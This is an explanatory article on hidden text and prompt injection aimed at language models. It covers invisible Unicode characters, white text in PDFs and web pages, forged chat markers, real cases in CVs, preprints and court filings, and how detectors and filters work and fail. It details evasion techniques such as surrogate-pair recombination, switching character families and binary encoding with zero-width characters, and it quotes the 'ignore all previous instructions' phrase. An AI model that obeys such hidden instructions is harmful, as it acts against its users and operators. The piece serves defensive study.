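# Detecting adversarial metadata in language-model inputs: methods and how attackers evade them

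## What hidden content is and how it reaches a model

Hidden content is anything in a file, web page or other input that a language model or its supporting software can read but a person viewing it cannot see. Much of it is harmless, and some is useful. For example, the text layer in a PDF lets people search the document and screen readers speak it aloud. Other hidden content is meant to change what the model does. People have found this kind in CVs, academic papers, court filings and personal web pages.

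Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gives a simple example using two PDFs of a school algebra quiz. They look the same on the page, with five problems, an ungraded example and an optional challenge, but the second also contains text that software can extract and readers can't see, including a sixth problem, t² − 11t + 24 = 0. Howard gave each file to two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, in fresh sessions, and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. Both assistants solved the five visible problems and the challenge in each version, and when given the second PDF, they also solved the hidden problem correctly (t is 3 or 8).

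The hidden text also told any AI solver to identify its provider and version, asked for a cryptographic signature, and included a line from *The Shining*. Neither assistant followed these instructions in its answer sheet. Claude noted that the sixth problem was missing from the printed page, and Codex described the notes aimed at AI as document content rather than instructions, but both still gave the solution to that problem. The evidence is thin, with one run per assistant per quiz, and Howard could not see how either assistant processed the PDF. It shows that assistants can act on hidden text, but not how often they do.

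The orders to the solver are *instruction injection*, hidden content that tells the model to do something. *Data injection* adds false or padded material, such as a concealed list of skills in a CV, without giving the model an order. The sixth problem is closer to data injection because it was worded for students and only made the quiz longer. A defence that looks only for suspicious commands would probably miss it.

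### Three versions of one document

The quiz worked because a document exists in three versions, and people tend to assume they match.

A stored file contains text, fonts, drawing instructions, comments and properties. Rendering turns the file into the page a person sees. Extraction turns it into plain text, which in many systems is all the model receives. In Howard's altered quiz, the extracted text had six problems, but the rendered page showed only five.

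Text hidden on a web page can also reach a model. For *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) published a fake council page about bin collections with six planted instructions. One was a visible note to AI assistants. The other five were in an HTML comment, a block that the page's styling stopped from displaying, white text on white, an image's alternative text and an element one pixel in size. The extraction software kept all ordinary text and ignored the styling, so four instructions reached the model looking no different from the collection days: the visible note, the undisplayed block, the white text and the one-pixel element. The software dropped the comment and the alternative text.

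Programs also differ in what text they extract from the same file. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025), a paper on finding hidden prompts in documents, reports that a common PDF extractor skips text on a layer that the file marks as off, while ChatGPT could still read it. A defender who checks a file with one extractor and feeds the model through another may not be checking the text the model receives.

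Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) point out in *CrackedPDFs* that flattening a PDF into plain text can discard positions, fonts, annotations and the settings that made a passage invisible. A filter that runs afterwards receives only the words, so it can't distinguish white text from black text.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input to make it do something its operator or user did not ask for. In the *direct* form, the attacker is the user and types the text. In the *indirect* form, the text comes in through outside content such as a file, an email or a web page, and the attacker may never use the system. Hidden content is mostly a concern in the indirect form. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model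 to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the CV for interview, so data submitted for scoring acts as an instruction.

SQL injection is a similar problem in older software. An attacker types database commands into a form field, and a poorly written program runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the data separate so that the database does not run data as a command. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes the flaw in language models as similar, because data and instructions do not reach the model in separate channels. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because the model has no second channel to move the data into, and this reason seems right. The model receives one sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one.

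Developers divide the sequence with *chat markers*, reserved strings or tokens that mark where the system's, the user's and the model's own turns begin and end. In agents (models that can act through tools), a further label marks what a tool returns. Developers train the model to give some of these roles more authority than others. The model should use a web page fetched by a tool as information for its answer, but never follow instructions in the page.

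Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well models follow this labelling internally. They wrapped identical web text in the markers of each role and trained small classifiers, called role probes, to tell from the model's internal activity which role it was assigning to each token. Because the text never varied, the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct markers and 83% with no markers at all. The passages still scored 85% when the researchers relabelled the whole conversation as the user's words, which showed that the model was identifying the role from the writing style rather than the label.

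The gardening conversation is one case on one small model, but the paper's behavioural results support the same conclusion. Ye and colleagues planted forged reasoning in models' inputs, and the attack succeeded 61% of the time. The success rate fell to 10% when another model rephrased the forgeries to remove the target model's characteristic style while keeping the argument. In a separate set of 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

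Planted instructions do not always work. In September 2026, Saxton gave the bin page to assistants by three routes. Each time, the assistant gave the correct price, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and followed none of them. It is less clear whether assistants would do the same with other pages. Ye and colleagues distinguish a model that registers where text came from, which should protect it against any wording, from one that has learned to refuse familiar attacks, which leaves it open to new ones. They think current defences mostly rely on memorising attacks. We cannot tell from Saxton's test which explanation is right, and Saxton does not rely on the refusals. Once the model has read a page, a program outside the model blocks writing, sending and running commands.

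### Where hidden content sits

The place that holds hidden content is its *carrier*. Carriers fall into four groups.

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes several characters with no visible shape, such as the zero-width space. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026), a paper on attacks against phishing detectors built on language models, stresses that hiding text does not depend on any single character. Many kinds of blank or barely visible characters can hide text from the user while leaving it readable to the model, so banning a short list of characters is unlikely to be enough.

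Colour, size or position can also hide ordinary text. White text on a white page is the most common case, according to Murray, who also lists tiny type, text underneath an image, text beyond the edge of the page and fully transparent text. Doctored fonts are an unusual case of the same kind, in which the stored character differs from the shape on the page.

Many file formats have fields that viewers never display, such as comments and document properties. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Lie*, used a comment in a *skill* file, a document that describes tools and procedures to an agent. Software that shows the file as a formatted page hides the comment, but the agent gets the raw file. The researchers asked two models to help format some code, and both proposed actions from the comment, including reading credential files.

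The last group is forged chat markers. In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) put imitation markers into the content that a tool returned, so that the model treated the attacker's text as a system or user turn. A forged marker can be visible text, but it counts as hidden content when it sits in one of the other carriers or in tool output that nobody displays.

Attackers can combine these techniques, for example by writing a forged marker in white text. The colour hides the marker and its form makes it look authoritative, so a defender may need different checks to detect each.

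### Before and after chatbots

Hiding text from people while showing it to software is much older than language models. Twenty-five years ago, site owners put extra keywords in white text on a white background so that search engines would rank their pages higher (Walsh, 2026, *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*).

Markwood, Shen and colleagues showed in *PDF Mirage* (2017) that a PDF could present one text to people and a different one to software. They built fonts that displayed one stored letter as another. Online services copied the stored letters and ignored the font, so they read different text from what appeared on screen. The researchers reproduced the system that the networking conference INFOCOM used to match papers with reviewers, and could steer a paper to a chosen reviewer. They also produced papers that got believably low similarity scores from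 the plagiarism checker Turnitin. Finally, they stored gibberish beneath the readable text of five well-known papers, and report that this fooled the search engines Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo but not Google.

Those cases targeted programs that counted and matched words. A language model can also follow instructions, so someone hiding text can ask it to do far more. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and in February 2023 *Not what you've signed up for* applied the idea to applications that read outside content. One of its demonstrations put a prompt in the middle of a full Wikipedia article.

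Murray traces hidden prompts in documents to March 2023, when Riedl put white text on his personal web page and got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to return false information about him. Later that year, job applicants were hiding text in their CVs the same way. The New York Times writer Kevin Roose afterwards added invisible text to his site asking AI models to portray him favourably. Chatbots were praising him within days, according to The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled*, though Roose acknowledged that this might have been a coincidence.

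By 2025, hidden prompts had turned up in academic preprints. Most asked for a positive review, but at least one asked any AI reviewer to include a particular phrase, in order to catch reviewers who had delegated the work to a model. Because the purpose varies, detecting hidden text is not enough to establish what it is for.

Hidden prompts next appeared in court filings. In August 2026, Koebler's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reported a filing with a hidden request that AI side with the person who wrote it. The plaintiff had no lawyer and hid more such requests after being caught, according to Techdirt's *prompt injection* page. A year earlier, Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel had warned that an AI assistant summarising a brief reads the whole text layer, including text a judge can't see.

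### Detectors, sanitisers and their scores

A *detector* flags an input as suspicious and leaves a person or another program to decide what to do. A *sanitiser* removes or rewrites the suspicious parts and passes on the rest. Saxton's extraction software accidentally acted as a sanitiser when it dropped the comment and the alternative text. A detector's false alarm holds up a harmless file, which somebody may notice, but a sanitiser's mistake can change the document without anyone noticing.

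Four measures come up constantly. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 files, of which 20 carry an attack (the numbers are invented):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |

*Recall* is the share of real attacks that the detector flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of flagged inputs that are real attacks, here 18 of 67, or about 27%. Nearly three out of four alarms are false, despite the high recall and low false-positive rate, because harmless files so outnumber attacks that even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than real detections.

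The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted, so it measures the model's behavior rather than the detector's. If the model obeyed one of the 20 attacks, the rate would be 5%. The rate can be low because a detector caught the attacks or because the model ignored them, and readers can't tell which from the rate alone. Researchers also define success differently. Chang and colleagues count a success only when the agent completes every step of the planted task, whereas Wang and colleagues count one as soon as the model's output names a forbidden tool, so rates from the two papers are not comparable.

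### What each side can see

NIST classifies attackers by what they control. Indirect prompt injection requires *resource control*, the ability to change documents or pages that the model will later read. This ability is usually limited. In Chang and colleagues' set-up, the attacker cannot see the user's request or the agent's internal prompts and must fit the whole attack into one piece of returned content. In Wang and colleagues' set-up, the attacker can add invisible text to a skill file but cannot alter the model or its tools.

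Attackers can choose the wording and the carrier, and they can try again. An *adaptive attacker* knows the defence or can query it, and changes the attack accordingly. David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases because there are endless ways to rephrase an instruction.

A defender who runs the pipeline can open the stored file, render it, extract its text and compare the three versions. Someone who uploads a PDF to a commercial assistant, as Howard did, may control none of those steps. A defender who gets only the extracted text cannot tell a hidden instruction from a visible one. Murray's paper prints many such instructions in plain view as examples, and a filter that checks only the text would probably flag it.

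## Finding and removing invisible characters

Checking for invisible characters is a sensible first step because the same check works on any text, whether it came from a PDF, an email or a tool. Unicode assigns each character a number called a *code point*, written as U+ followed by a hexadecimal number, so capital A is U+0041. Software displays a character by looking up its shape in a font, but under the Unicode standard it should display nothing for certain code points that it doesn't support.

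A program called a *tokeniser* converts code points, or the bytes that store them, into tokens for a language model. This process doesn't involve fonts, so an invisible character can become tokens just as a letter does. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that tokenisers usually turn each variation selector, one kind of invisible character, into a fixed block of three or four tokens. Two sources offer explanations, which they don't test, for how models make sense of tokens from invisible characters. *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, a post on Johann Rehberger's security blog Embrace The Red, suggests that models learned to do so because their training data contained such characters. Cisco attributes this ability to the tokeniser, which splits each invisible tag character into parts that reveal the ordinary letter.

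In most browsers, the sample file in Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* appears as two square brackets with nothing between them. A script that lists its code points finds twelve tag characters between the brackets, spelling the blog's name.

### Which characters to look for

| Family | Code points | Ordinary use | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag characters | U+E0000 to U+E007F | Flags of England, Scotland and Wales | Hidden messages, split words |
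| Zero-width characters | U+200B to U+200D, U+2060, U+FEFF | Persian and Indic spelling, joined emoji | Hidden messages, split words |
| Variation selectors | U+FE00 to U+FE0F, U+E0100 to U+E01EF | Choosing between two forms of a character | Hidden messages |
| Direction controls | U+200E, U+200F, U+202A to U+202E, U+2066 to U+2069 | Mixing Arabic or Hebrew with English | Showing text in a different order from the stored one |
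| Look-alike letters | Many scripts | Ordinary Cyrillic, Greek and other writing | Disguising a word from a filter |

Tag characters are the best known of these. They mirror ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation, so they can spell out a whole invisible English sentence. They were meant for labelling the language of a text, and today their only regular use is in a few flag emoji. In January 2024 Riley Goodside showed that tag characters in pasted text could make ChatGPT generate an image the user had not asked for. Rehberger has since hidden them in a skill file, as described in Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills*.

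Variation selectors normally follow a character and choose its form, for example a colour emoji rather than a black-and-white one. There are 256 of them, one for each byte value, so a long run of them can carry any data. Direction controls and look-alike letters make the displayed text differ from the stored text rather than hiding a message. For example, a Cyrillic а can replace the Latin a in a word that a filter searches for.

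### The procedure

The first step is to decode the input into code points, using the right encoding. Some Language Log readers on Windows saw a row of accented letters and symbols between the brackets because their browsers had guessed the wrong encoding. A scanner that made the same mistake would find no tag characters. HTML and JSON can also represent a character as an escape code, so the scan should come after extraction has turned these codes into characters. It should cover every string that will reach the model, including field names and values in structured data.

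The next step is to count the characters in each family and note where they are. Cisco offers a detection rule that fires when a text has more than ten tag characters. One England flag emoji contains six, so it would pass, but two would set off a false alarm. The rule would also miss a short message with a few scattered tag characters, so a count works better alongside a check of their positions.

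Tracking counts over time is also useful. Microsoft (2026) built a search for tag characters in email, expecting to find hidden instructions to AI assistants. Daily matches rose from about 21,000 messages on February 8 to more than 1.3 million the next day, and later peaked at 2.37 million. The messages were phishing about business loans, with a single invisible character inserted into words such as "funding" to get past email filters. Microsoft found no instructions to AI in the messages it examined. Other layers of its protection flagged over 99% of the messages without relying on the tag characters.

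The third step is to compare what the scan found with an *allowlist*, a list of permitted uses. A useful allowlist describes sequences rather than single characters. It might permit a zero-width joiner between two emoji but not between two English letters. It might also permit one variation selector after a character that has alternative forms, but not twenty in a row. Direction controls are appropriate in a document that contains Arabic or Hebrew, but an English CV rarely needs them.

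The filter then removes every character the allowlist doesn't permit, and runs again until a pass changes nothing. Look-alike letters are an exception, since deleting them would damage the word. Flagging words that mix scripts works better, as does comparing words using Unicode's published table of confusable characters.

The last step is to log the result. The log should record code points as numbers, because the analyst can't see invisible characters if they are printed directly. FireTail (2026), a security company, warns that a reviewer reading logs may see only a harmless emoji where the model received an instruction. The log should also keep the original input and the positions of the removed characters, so that someone can later work out what the text contained.

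### What normalisation does and doesn't do

Unicode often has several ways to store what a reader would call the same character. *Normalisation* converts them to one standard form. Security filters most often use NFKC, the form that makes the most extensive changes. It turns the full-width letters used in East Asian text into ordinary ones and splits a joined "fi" into two letters. Arcis, a security site, recommends running NFKC before any filter because a pattern written for plain letters won't match full-width ones. A milder form, NFC, combines a letter and its accent into one character but leaves full-width letters unchanged.

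NFKC normalisation alone solves almost none of the problem, because it leaves invisible characters unchanged, including tag characters, zero-width characters, variation selectors and direction controls. It also leaves the Cyrillic а unchanged, because Unicode treats it as a different letter from the similar-looking Latin a.

NFKC normalisation can damage legitimate text. It turns a superscript 2 into an ordinary 2, so if an algebra quiz stored its exponents as superscript characters, t² would reach the model as t2. To avoid this, a system can run its filters on a normalised copy and send the model the original text with only the forbidden characters removed.

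### Two filters that go wrong

AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* works through both of the following cases.

The flag of England is a sequence of seven code points: a black flag, tag characters for the letters g, b, e, n and g, and a tag that ends the sequence. Software that supports the sequence draws it as one English flag. A filter that deletes the whole tag block leaves a plain black flag. AWS accepts this loss because it affects so few flags. Microsoft's first search matched harmless messages because they contained the flags of England, Scotland or Wales. After Microsoft excluded those flags, the remaining matches were mostly harmless traces from security companies and mail providers, and they were few enough that the February jump stood out.

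An allowlist should match the complete flag, from the black flag to the closing tag. If it exempts whatever tags follow a black flag, an attacker can get a hidden message through by putting a black flag in front of it.

The second case depends on how computers store text. UTF-16, the encoding Java uses for strings, stores common characters in one 16-bit unit. Code points above U+FFFF, which include all the tag characters, need two units, a high half followed by a low half. Suppose a text contains two high halves and then two low halves. Java reads the middle two as a tag character and treats the outer two as strays:

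| Stage | What the text contains |
|---|---|
| Before filtering | stray high half, tag character, stray low half |
| After one pass | high half, low half |
| How Java reads the result | a new tag character |

Even when a filter works correctly, deleting a character can bring together two stray halves that form the very character it was meant to remove. AWS therefore repeats the pass until the text stops changing and deletes any stray halves. Python doesn't join the halves in this way, so one pass is enough there, but AWS still removes the strays because some models can recombine them.

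AWS's corrected Java code would mistakenly delete rare Chinese characters between U+2D800 and U+2DFFF, because its test for stray surrogate halves checks only the last 16 bits of each code point. Few users would notice, but the bug is a good reason to test a filter on ordinary text in many languages as well as on attacks.

### The cost of removing too much

The zero-width characters cause the most difficulty because millions of people need them. Many Persian words are spelled with a zero-width non-joiner, which separates two letters that would otherwise connect, without adding a space. Graves warns in *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) that removing every zero-width character would also break Indic scripts and emoji made of several parts. For instance, the emoji for a woman working in technology combines a woman and a laptop with a zero-width joiner, and removing the joiner leaves two separate emoji.

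Published filters differ in which characters they keep. GitHub has a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that connects models to outside tools. The server's filter, in the code hosted by Glama, deletes the non-joiner and keeps the joiner, which preserves most joined emoji but breaks Persian words that use the non-joiner. In February 2026, GitHub's *Add Unicode hardening to markdown sanitization functions* gave a different product a filter that deletes both. Neither choice is obviously wrong for a tool that mostly handles code in English, but either would be a poor default for a service that processes people's letters.

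Graves suggests a narrower filter that detects the patterns hidden messages make. It leaves ordinary writing alone, but it catches only patterns the defender already knows.

### Why attackers change families

GitHub's MCP filter is a *blocklist*, a list of forbidden characters. It covers tag characters, direction controls and several zero-width characters, but not variation selectors. An attacker who finds that one family of characters no longer works can easily try another.

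Rehberger's tool began with tag characters and added variation selectors after another researcher described them. Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* then showed that any two invisible characters can encode any text in binary. A blocklist therefore fails if it misses just two invisible characters, and Rehberger expects that more exist than the tool lists.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a broader method. According to *Prompt Injection Defense*, an analysis of version 2.1.88, it applies NFKC and then deletes whole Unicode categories (formatting characters, private-use characters and unassigned code points), repeating the process up to ten times. This removes tags and zero-width characters without having to list each one, but it also removes both joiners. It misses variation selectors because Unicode puts them in the same category as combining accents.

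An allowlist filter removes any character that no rule permits, so the defender doesn't need to know every trick in advance. Someone hiding text would have to fit it into permitted sequences, which leaves very little room. Binary codes are especially easy to spot because they are long. In Graves's tests, a 12-character message took 96 invisible characters, while legitimate text rarely needs more than one or two invisible characters in a row.

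The drawback is upkeep, because new emoji and new languages need new rules, and somebody has to notice when a rule is missing. This could be a lot of work for a service with users in many countries. Mistakes would at least lead to complaints about broken text, whereas a gap in a blocklist may go unnoticed.

### Do models obey invisible text?

Graves ran the most detailed test, collecting 8,308 answers from five models. Each model got a trivia question with a hidden instruction to give a different answer. The instruction was written in tag characters or in a binary code made of zero-width characters, and the attack succeeded if the model gave only the answer specified in the instruction. In some runs, the model could execute Python code. Some runs also included a hint in the system prompt, ranging from a note that certain code points were present to full instructions for decoding them.

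| Model | No code tool | Code tool | Zero-width binary | Tag characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 18.2% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

The first two columns of figures combine both encodings, and the last two combine runs with and without the tool. The tool made the largest difference, since a model that can run code can decode the characters with a short program instead of recognising them itself. The more effective encoding also varied by model. With the tool and a hint, Claude Opus 4 followed instructions hidden in tag characters every time and those in zero-width binary in 48% to 68% of cases. GPT-5.2 followed instructions in zero-width binary about 70% of the time and those in tag characters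 almost never. An attacker could include both encodings, so a filter for only one would protect some models and do little for others.

These rates are much higher than an outside attacker should expect. Three quarters of the hidden-text conditions included a hint in the system prompt, and an attacker who can only plant text in a web page can't add one. Without a hint, no model obeyed more than 1.1% of the time when it had no tool, and rates with the tool ranged from 0% to 11%. The higher rates measure what models can decode when asked, which would matter if an attacker also controlled a tool description or another part of the prompt.

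Hidden text that told the model to ignore its previous instructions had mixed effects. Claude Opus 4's rate fell from 32.0% to 23.9% and GPT-5.2's fell from 11.8% to 6.1%, but Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 43.7% to 59.6%. Some models may have learned to resist that familiar phrase, though evidently not all.

Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026), in *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, got far higher rates without any hint. To catch students who paste an assignment into a chatbot, teachers use tag characters to hide an instruction in the assignment, telling the model to add a reminder about academic honesty and a fixed code to its answer. The paper rated 13 model configurations using twelve trials per model combined with earlier reports. Five always added the code, including the groups for Claude 3 to 4, Gemini 1.5 to 3 and Grok 4 Fast. Two sometimes added it,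 and six never did.

Claude 4 almost never followed unprompted tag characters in one study and always did in the other. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this gap. Graves's instruction contradicted the visible question, and an answer that included both responses didn't count as a success. The teachers' instruction only asked for an extra line, which a model could add while still doing the assignment. It was also in the user's message, where models are trained to follow instructions, rather than in a web page or file. Neither study gives a good estimate of how often a model would follow invisible text in a document it had fetched.

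Students can get around this scheme with plain-language prompts. In August 2026, Aiersilan and colleagues tested Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash, and each model added the code in all six trials. Telling the model to ignore instructions inside the pasted text reduced this to at most one trial per model. Asking the model to restate the assignment, then pasting the restatement into a new session, prevented it every time because the restatement contained no tag characters. Asking for an answer with no extra lines worked on Gemini 3.6 Flash but hardly at all on the two larger models, which followed the invisible request over the visible one.

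### Which products remove these characters

FireTail tested six assistants with tag characters in September 2025. Cyber Security News reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to remove them, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were vulnerable. Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini* divides the assistants the same way. FireTail reported the problem to Google, which replied that it would take no action. In January 2026 FireTail published a second test, which used variation selectors hidden behind an emoji.

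| Product | Tags, September 2025 | Variation selectors, January 2026 | Tags, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Apparently removed | No effect | No effect, apparently removed |
| Copilot | Apparently removed | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude | Apparently removed | No effect | Reached the model |
| Gemini | Vulnerable | Worked | Obeyed |
| Grok | Vulnerable | Worked on second attempt | Obeyed |
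| DeepSeek | Vulnerable | No effect | Sometimes obeyed |
| Meta's models | Not tested | No effect | No effect |

The last column comes from Aiersilan and colleagues. The evidence is fairly consistent that ChatGPT removes tag characters and that Gemini and Grok let them through. The results for Claude conflict. When Aiersilan and colleagues gave the hidden request to Claude Opus 5, it warned the user that the message contained hidden characters and summarised what they asked for, which it couldn't have done if the characters had been removed. FireTail may have mistaken a refusal for a filter, since an assistant that ignores hidden text gives the same answer as one that never receives it. Or Anthropic may have changed the product between the two tests.

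The same uncertainty applies to Meta's Llama models. Aiersilan and colleagues think the Llama tokeniser drops the tag characters. But *Imperceptible Jailbreaking* found that Llama 3.1's tokeniser converts variation selectors into tokens, so it is not clear why it would drop tags.

A company may also filter some inputs to a model but not others. *Prompt Injection Defense* lists calls to Claude Code's filter for an MCP server's tools and prompt templates, but none for CLAUDE.md, the file of instructions that a user keeps in a project. The analysis treats that file as the user's own words, which seems risky if the project came from somebody else. It also describes tool results as filtered but shows no call that filters them. Zscaler's *Output Sanitization* describes a stricter approach, in which the company's MCP server cleans every string in every tool result before sending it.

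Other software that handles text before it reaches the model doesn't reliably remove invisible characters. Aiersilan and colleagues passed a 256-byte hidden message through Word, Google Docs, PDF text export, Gmail, Outlook and Slack, and recovered it intact from each. The message was lost in posts on X and in some versions of Apple Notes.

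## Comparing a document's visible page with its extracted text

A defender can compare the rendered page with its extracted text and look for any passage that software can extract but nobody can see on the page. This doesn't require a list of every hiding method. It catches white text on a white page, which a filter for invisible characters misses because the letters themselves are ordinary.

Sometimes a person notices the mismatch. Koebler reports that the Connecticut plaintiff whose filings asked AI to take the plaintiff's side typed the requests in white 3-point letters. According to the law firm Harris Beach Murtha's alert *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court*, Judge Walter Spader was reading the filings on paper when he noticed odd stretches of white space, and the court looked more closely and found the text. Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s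 Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes the judge's decision of August 6, which says the court doesn't use AI to review filings, so the hidden text affected no ruling. The judge penalised the attempt anyway, and the plaintiff must now file on paper.

The gaps appeared because white letters take up as much room as black ones. Text beyond the edge of the page or on a switched-off layer leaves no gap, so even a careful reader wouldn't notice it. We also can't tell from this case how many similar filings went unnoticed.

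### How PhantomLint works

Murray's program PhantomLint automates the comparison for PDFs and web pages. It uses *optical character recognition* (OCR), which turns a picture of text back into text. OCR is slow, so PhantomLint runs it only on passages whose wording already looks suspicious:

1. Split the document into small blocks of text, such as a paragraph.
2. Search each block for suspicious spans. By default, a small language model compares short stretches of the block with ten phrases, including "give a positive review" and "this candidate is well qualified". It compares meaning, so the wording doesn't have to match exactly.
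3. If a block has a suspicious span, find the smallest area of the page that contains the block and render that area as an image.
4. Run OCR on the image.
5. List the words in the block that OCR didn't find, and join neighbouring ones into spans.
6. Report a hidden prompt wherever these missing spans overlap the suspicious ones.

Suppose one block of a CV says "Managed a team of six" in black and "this candidate is well qualified" in white. Step 2 marks the white sentence as suspicious. OCR returns only the black words, so PhantomLint reports the missing white ones. If both sentences were in black, OCR would find them both and PhantomLint would report nothing.

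The area OCR reads has to be small because the same words may be visible elsewhere on the page. If OCR read the whole page, it would find the visible copy of a prompt, and the program would wrongly treat a hidden copy as visible too.

PhantomLint switches on hidden layers and widens the page boundaries of a PDF so that its extractor doesn't skip text there. The image used for OCR should still show the page as a reader would see it, because these changes could otherwise make the hidden text visible. Murray's published pseudocode stops at the first suspicious block, even if that block is visible. A working version should check every block, since a harmless visible example on page 1 could otherwise keep it from finding a hidden prompt on page 5.

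### What PhantomLint found

Murray first made 26 test files (16 PDFs and 10 web pages) that hid prompts in nine ways. PhantomLint found the prompt in every file.

PhantomLint also found the hidden prompt in all 113 real documents that Murray collected, mostly CVs and academic preprints, and flagged none of six documents with visible prompts. But Murray found most of these documents by searching Google for phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", which is also on PhantomLint's list. The perfect score therefore shows that the comparison works on familiar wording, but is weak evidence that it would catch prompts with unusual wording. Murray also counted finding any part of a prompt as a success, so deleting only the flagged words could leave some of the instruction behind.

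Murray ran PhantomLint on the 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, to measure false alarms. It flagged three, all wrongly, a false-positive rate of about 0.09%. OCR had misread non-English letters in two of them and very small print in the third. Murray chose this conference because its organisers had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, yet PhantomLint found none. The authors may have removed the prompts before publication, or PhantomLint may have missed them.

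The program took 68 seconds per paper on a 2021 laptop, or about 62 hours for the whole conference. That is fast enough for a journal editor checking a few submissions, but probably too slow for a service that handles thousands of uploads an hour.

PhantomLint's biggest weakness is that it runs OCR only on text whose wording resembles one of ten phrases. A hidden list of programming languages resembles none of them, so the program never runs OCR on it.

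### Two detectors for resumes

In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead checked visibility first. They studied 196,682 resumes from the recruitment software company hireEZ, which had removed names and contact details. Of these, 83,277 came from a product that matches candidates to jobs and dated from July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from employers' applicant tracking systems and went back to July 2019.

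Their rule-based detector takes four measurements of each piece of text and flags it if any one falls below a threshold:

| Measurement | Threshold | What a low value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Font size | 4 points | Type too small to read |
| Distance between text and background colours | 15 | White or nearly white text on white |
| Variation in pixel brightness (standard deviation) | 3.0 | Text that blends into its background |
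| Share of pixels that differ from the background | 1.5% | Text that leaves almost no ink on the page |

The colour measurement treats the red, green and blue values, each from 0 to 255, as coordinates and calculates the straight-line distance between two colours:

d = √((R₁ − R₂)² + (G₁ − G₂)² + (B₁ − B₂)²)

Black text on white paper has a distance of about 442. White text on white paper has a distance of 0, and text one shade off white has a distance of about 1.7.

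About 2% of resumes contain text that fails one of these rules. GPT-5 is then given only the flagged excerpts and classifies each as attempted manipulation or an accident, such as a leftover watermark.

The other detector gives GPT-5 an image of every page and all the extracted text, and prompts it to list the passages that aren't visible in the images. This needs no thresholds, so it might catch hiding methods that the rules miss. But the model has to compare the whole document at once, and it often timed out on resumes longer than 20 pages.

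Both detectors produced results for 62,029 of the recent resumes. The researchers then checked samples by hand:

| Flagged by | Resumes | Checked | Real manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Rules only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Vision model only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

These samples give an estimate of each detector's precision. The rule-based detector flagged 793 resumes. If all 517 shared cases and 60% of the other 276 were real, about 683 of its flags were correct, a precision of 86.1%. The same calculation gives 92.7% for the vision model.

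The rules led to false alarms when they flagged decorative text, watermark fragments and unusual headers, which GPT-5 then misclassified as manipulation. The vision model often labeled plainly visible text as hidden.

The rule-based detector took 1.35 seconds and cost $0.0001 per resume, compared with 24.82 seconds and $0.0134 for the vision model. Checking the full collection would cost about $20 with the rules and $2,680 with the vision model, so Zhang and colleagues used the rules. The company now runs both. For most organisations, it seems better to run the rules on every file and then check the doubtful ones with the vision model.

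### Why detectors that read only the text failed

Zhang and colleagues also tried three general prompt-injection detectors, which use only the extracted text. The test set had 10,000 resumes, 100 of which contained hidden manipulation.

| Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 5% | 45.5% |
| PromptArmor | 7% | 58.3% |
| DataSentinel | 87% | 0.9% |

PromptGuard and PromptArmor missed nearly everything because they detect instructions, and most of the hidden text contained none. DataSentinel's high recall is misleading because its precision implies that it flagged more than nine in ten of all the resumes.

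The test used 100 manipulated resumes that both of the researchers' own detectors had already caught, so it can't measure how much better those detectors are than general ones. It still shows that general detectors are poorly suited to this problem.

### How common hidden text is in resumes

The rule-based detector flagged 2,030 resumes, about 1% of the total. Data injection made up 90.5% of the flagged cases in the recent collection and 95.7% in the older one. Applicants most often hid lists of skills, and some copied the requirements from the job advert. The few who hid instructions usually combined several familiar tricks. None used the computer-generated gibberish that academic researchers use to attack particular models.

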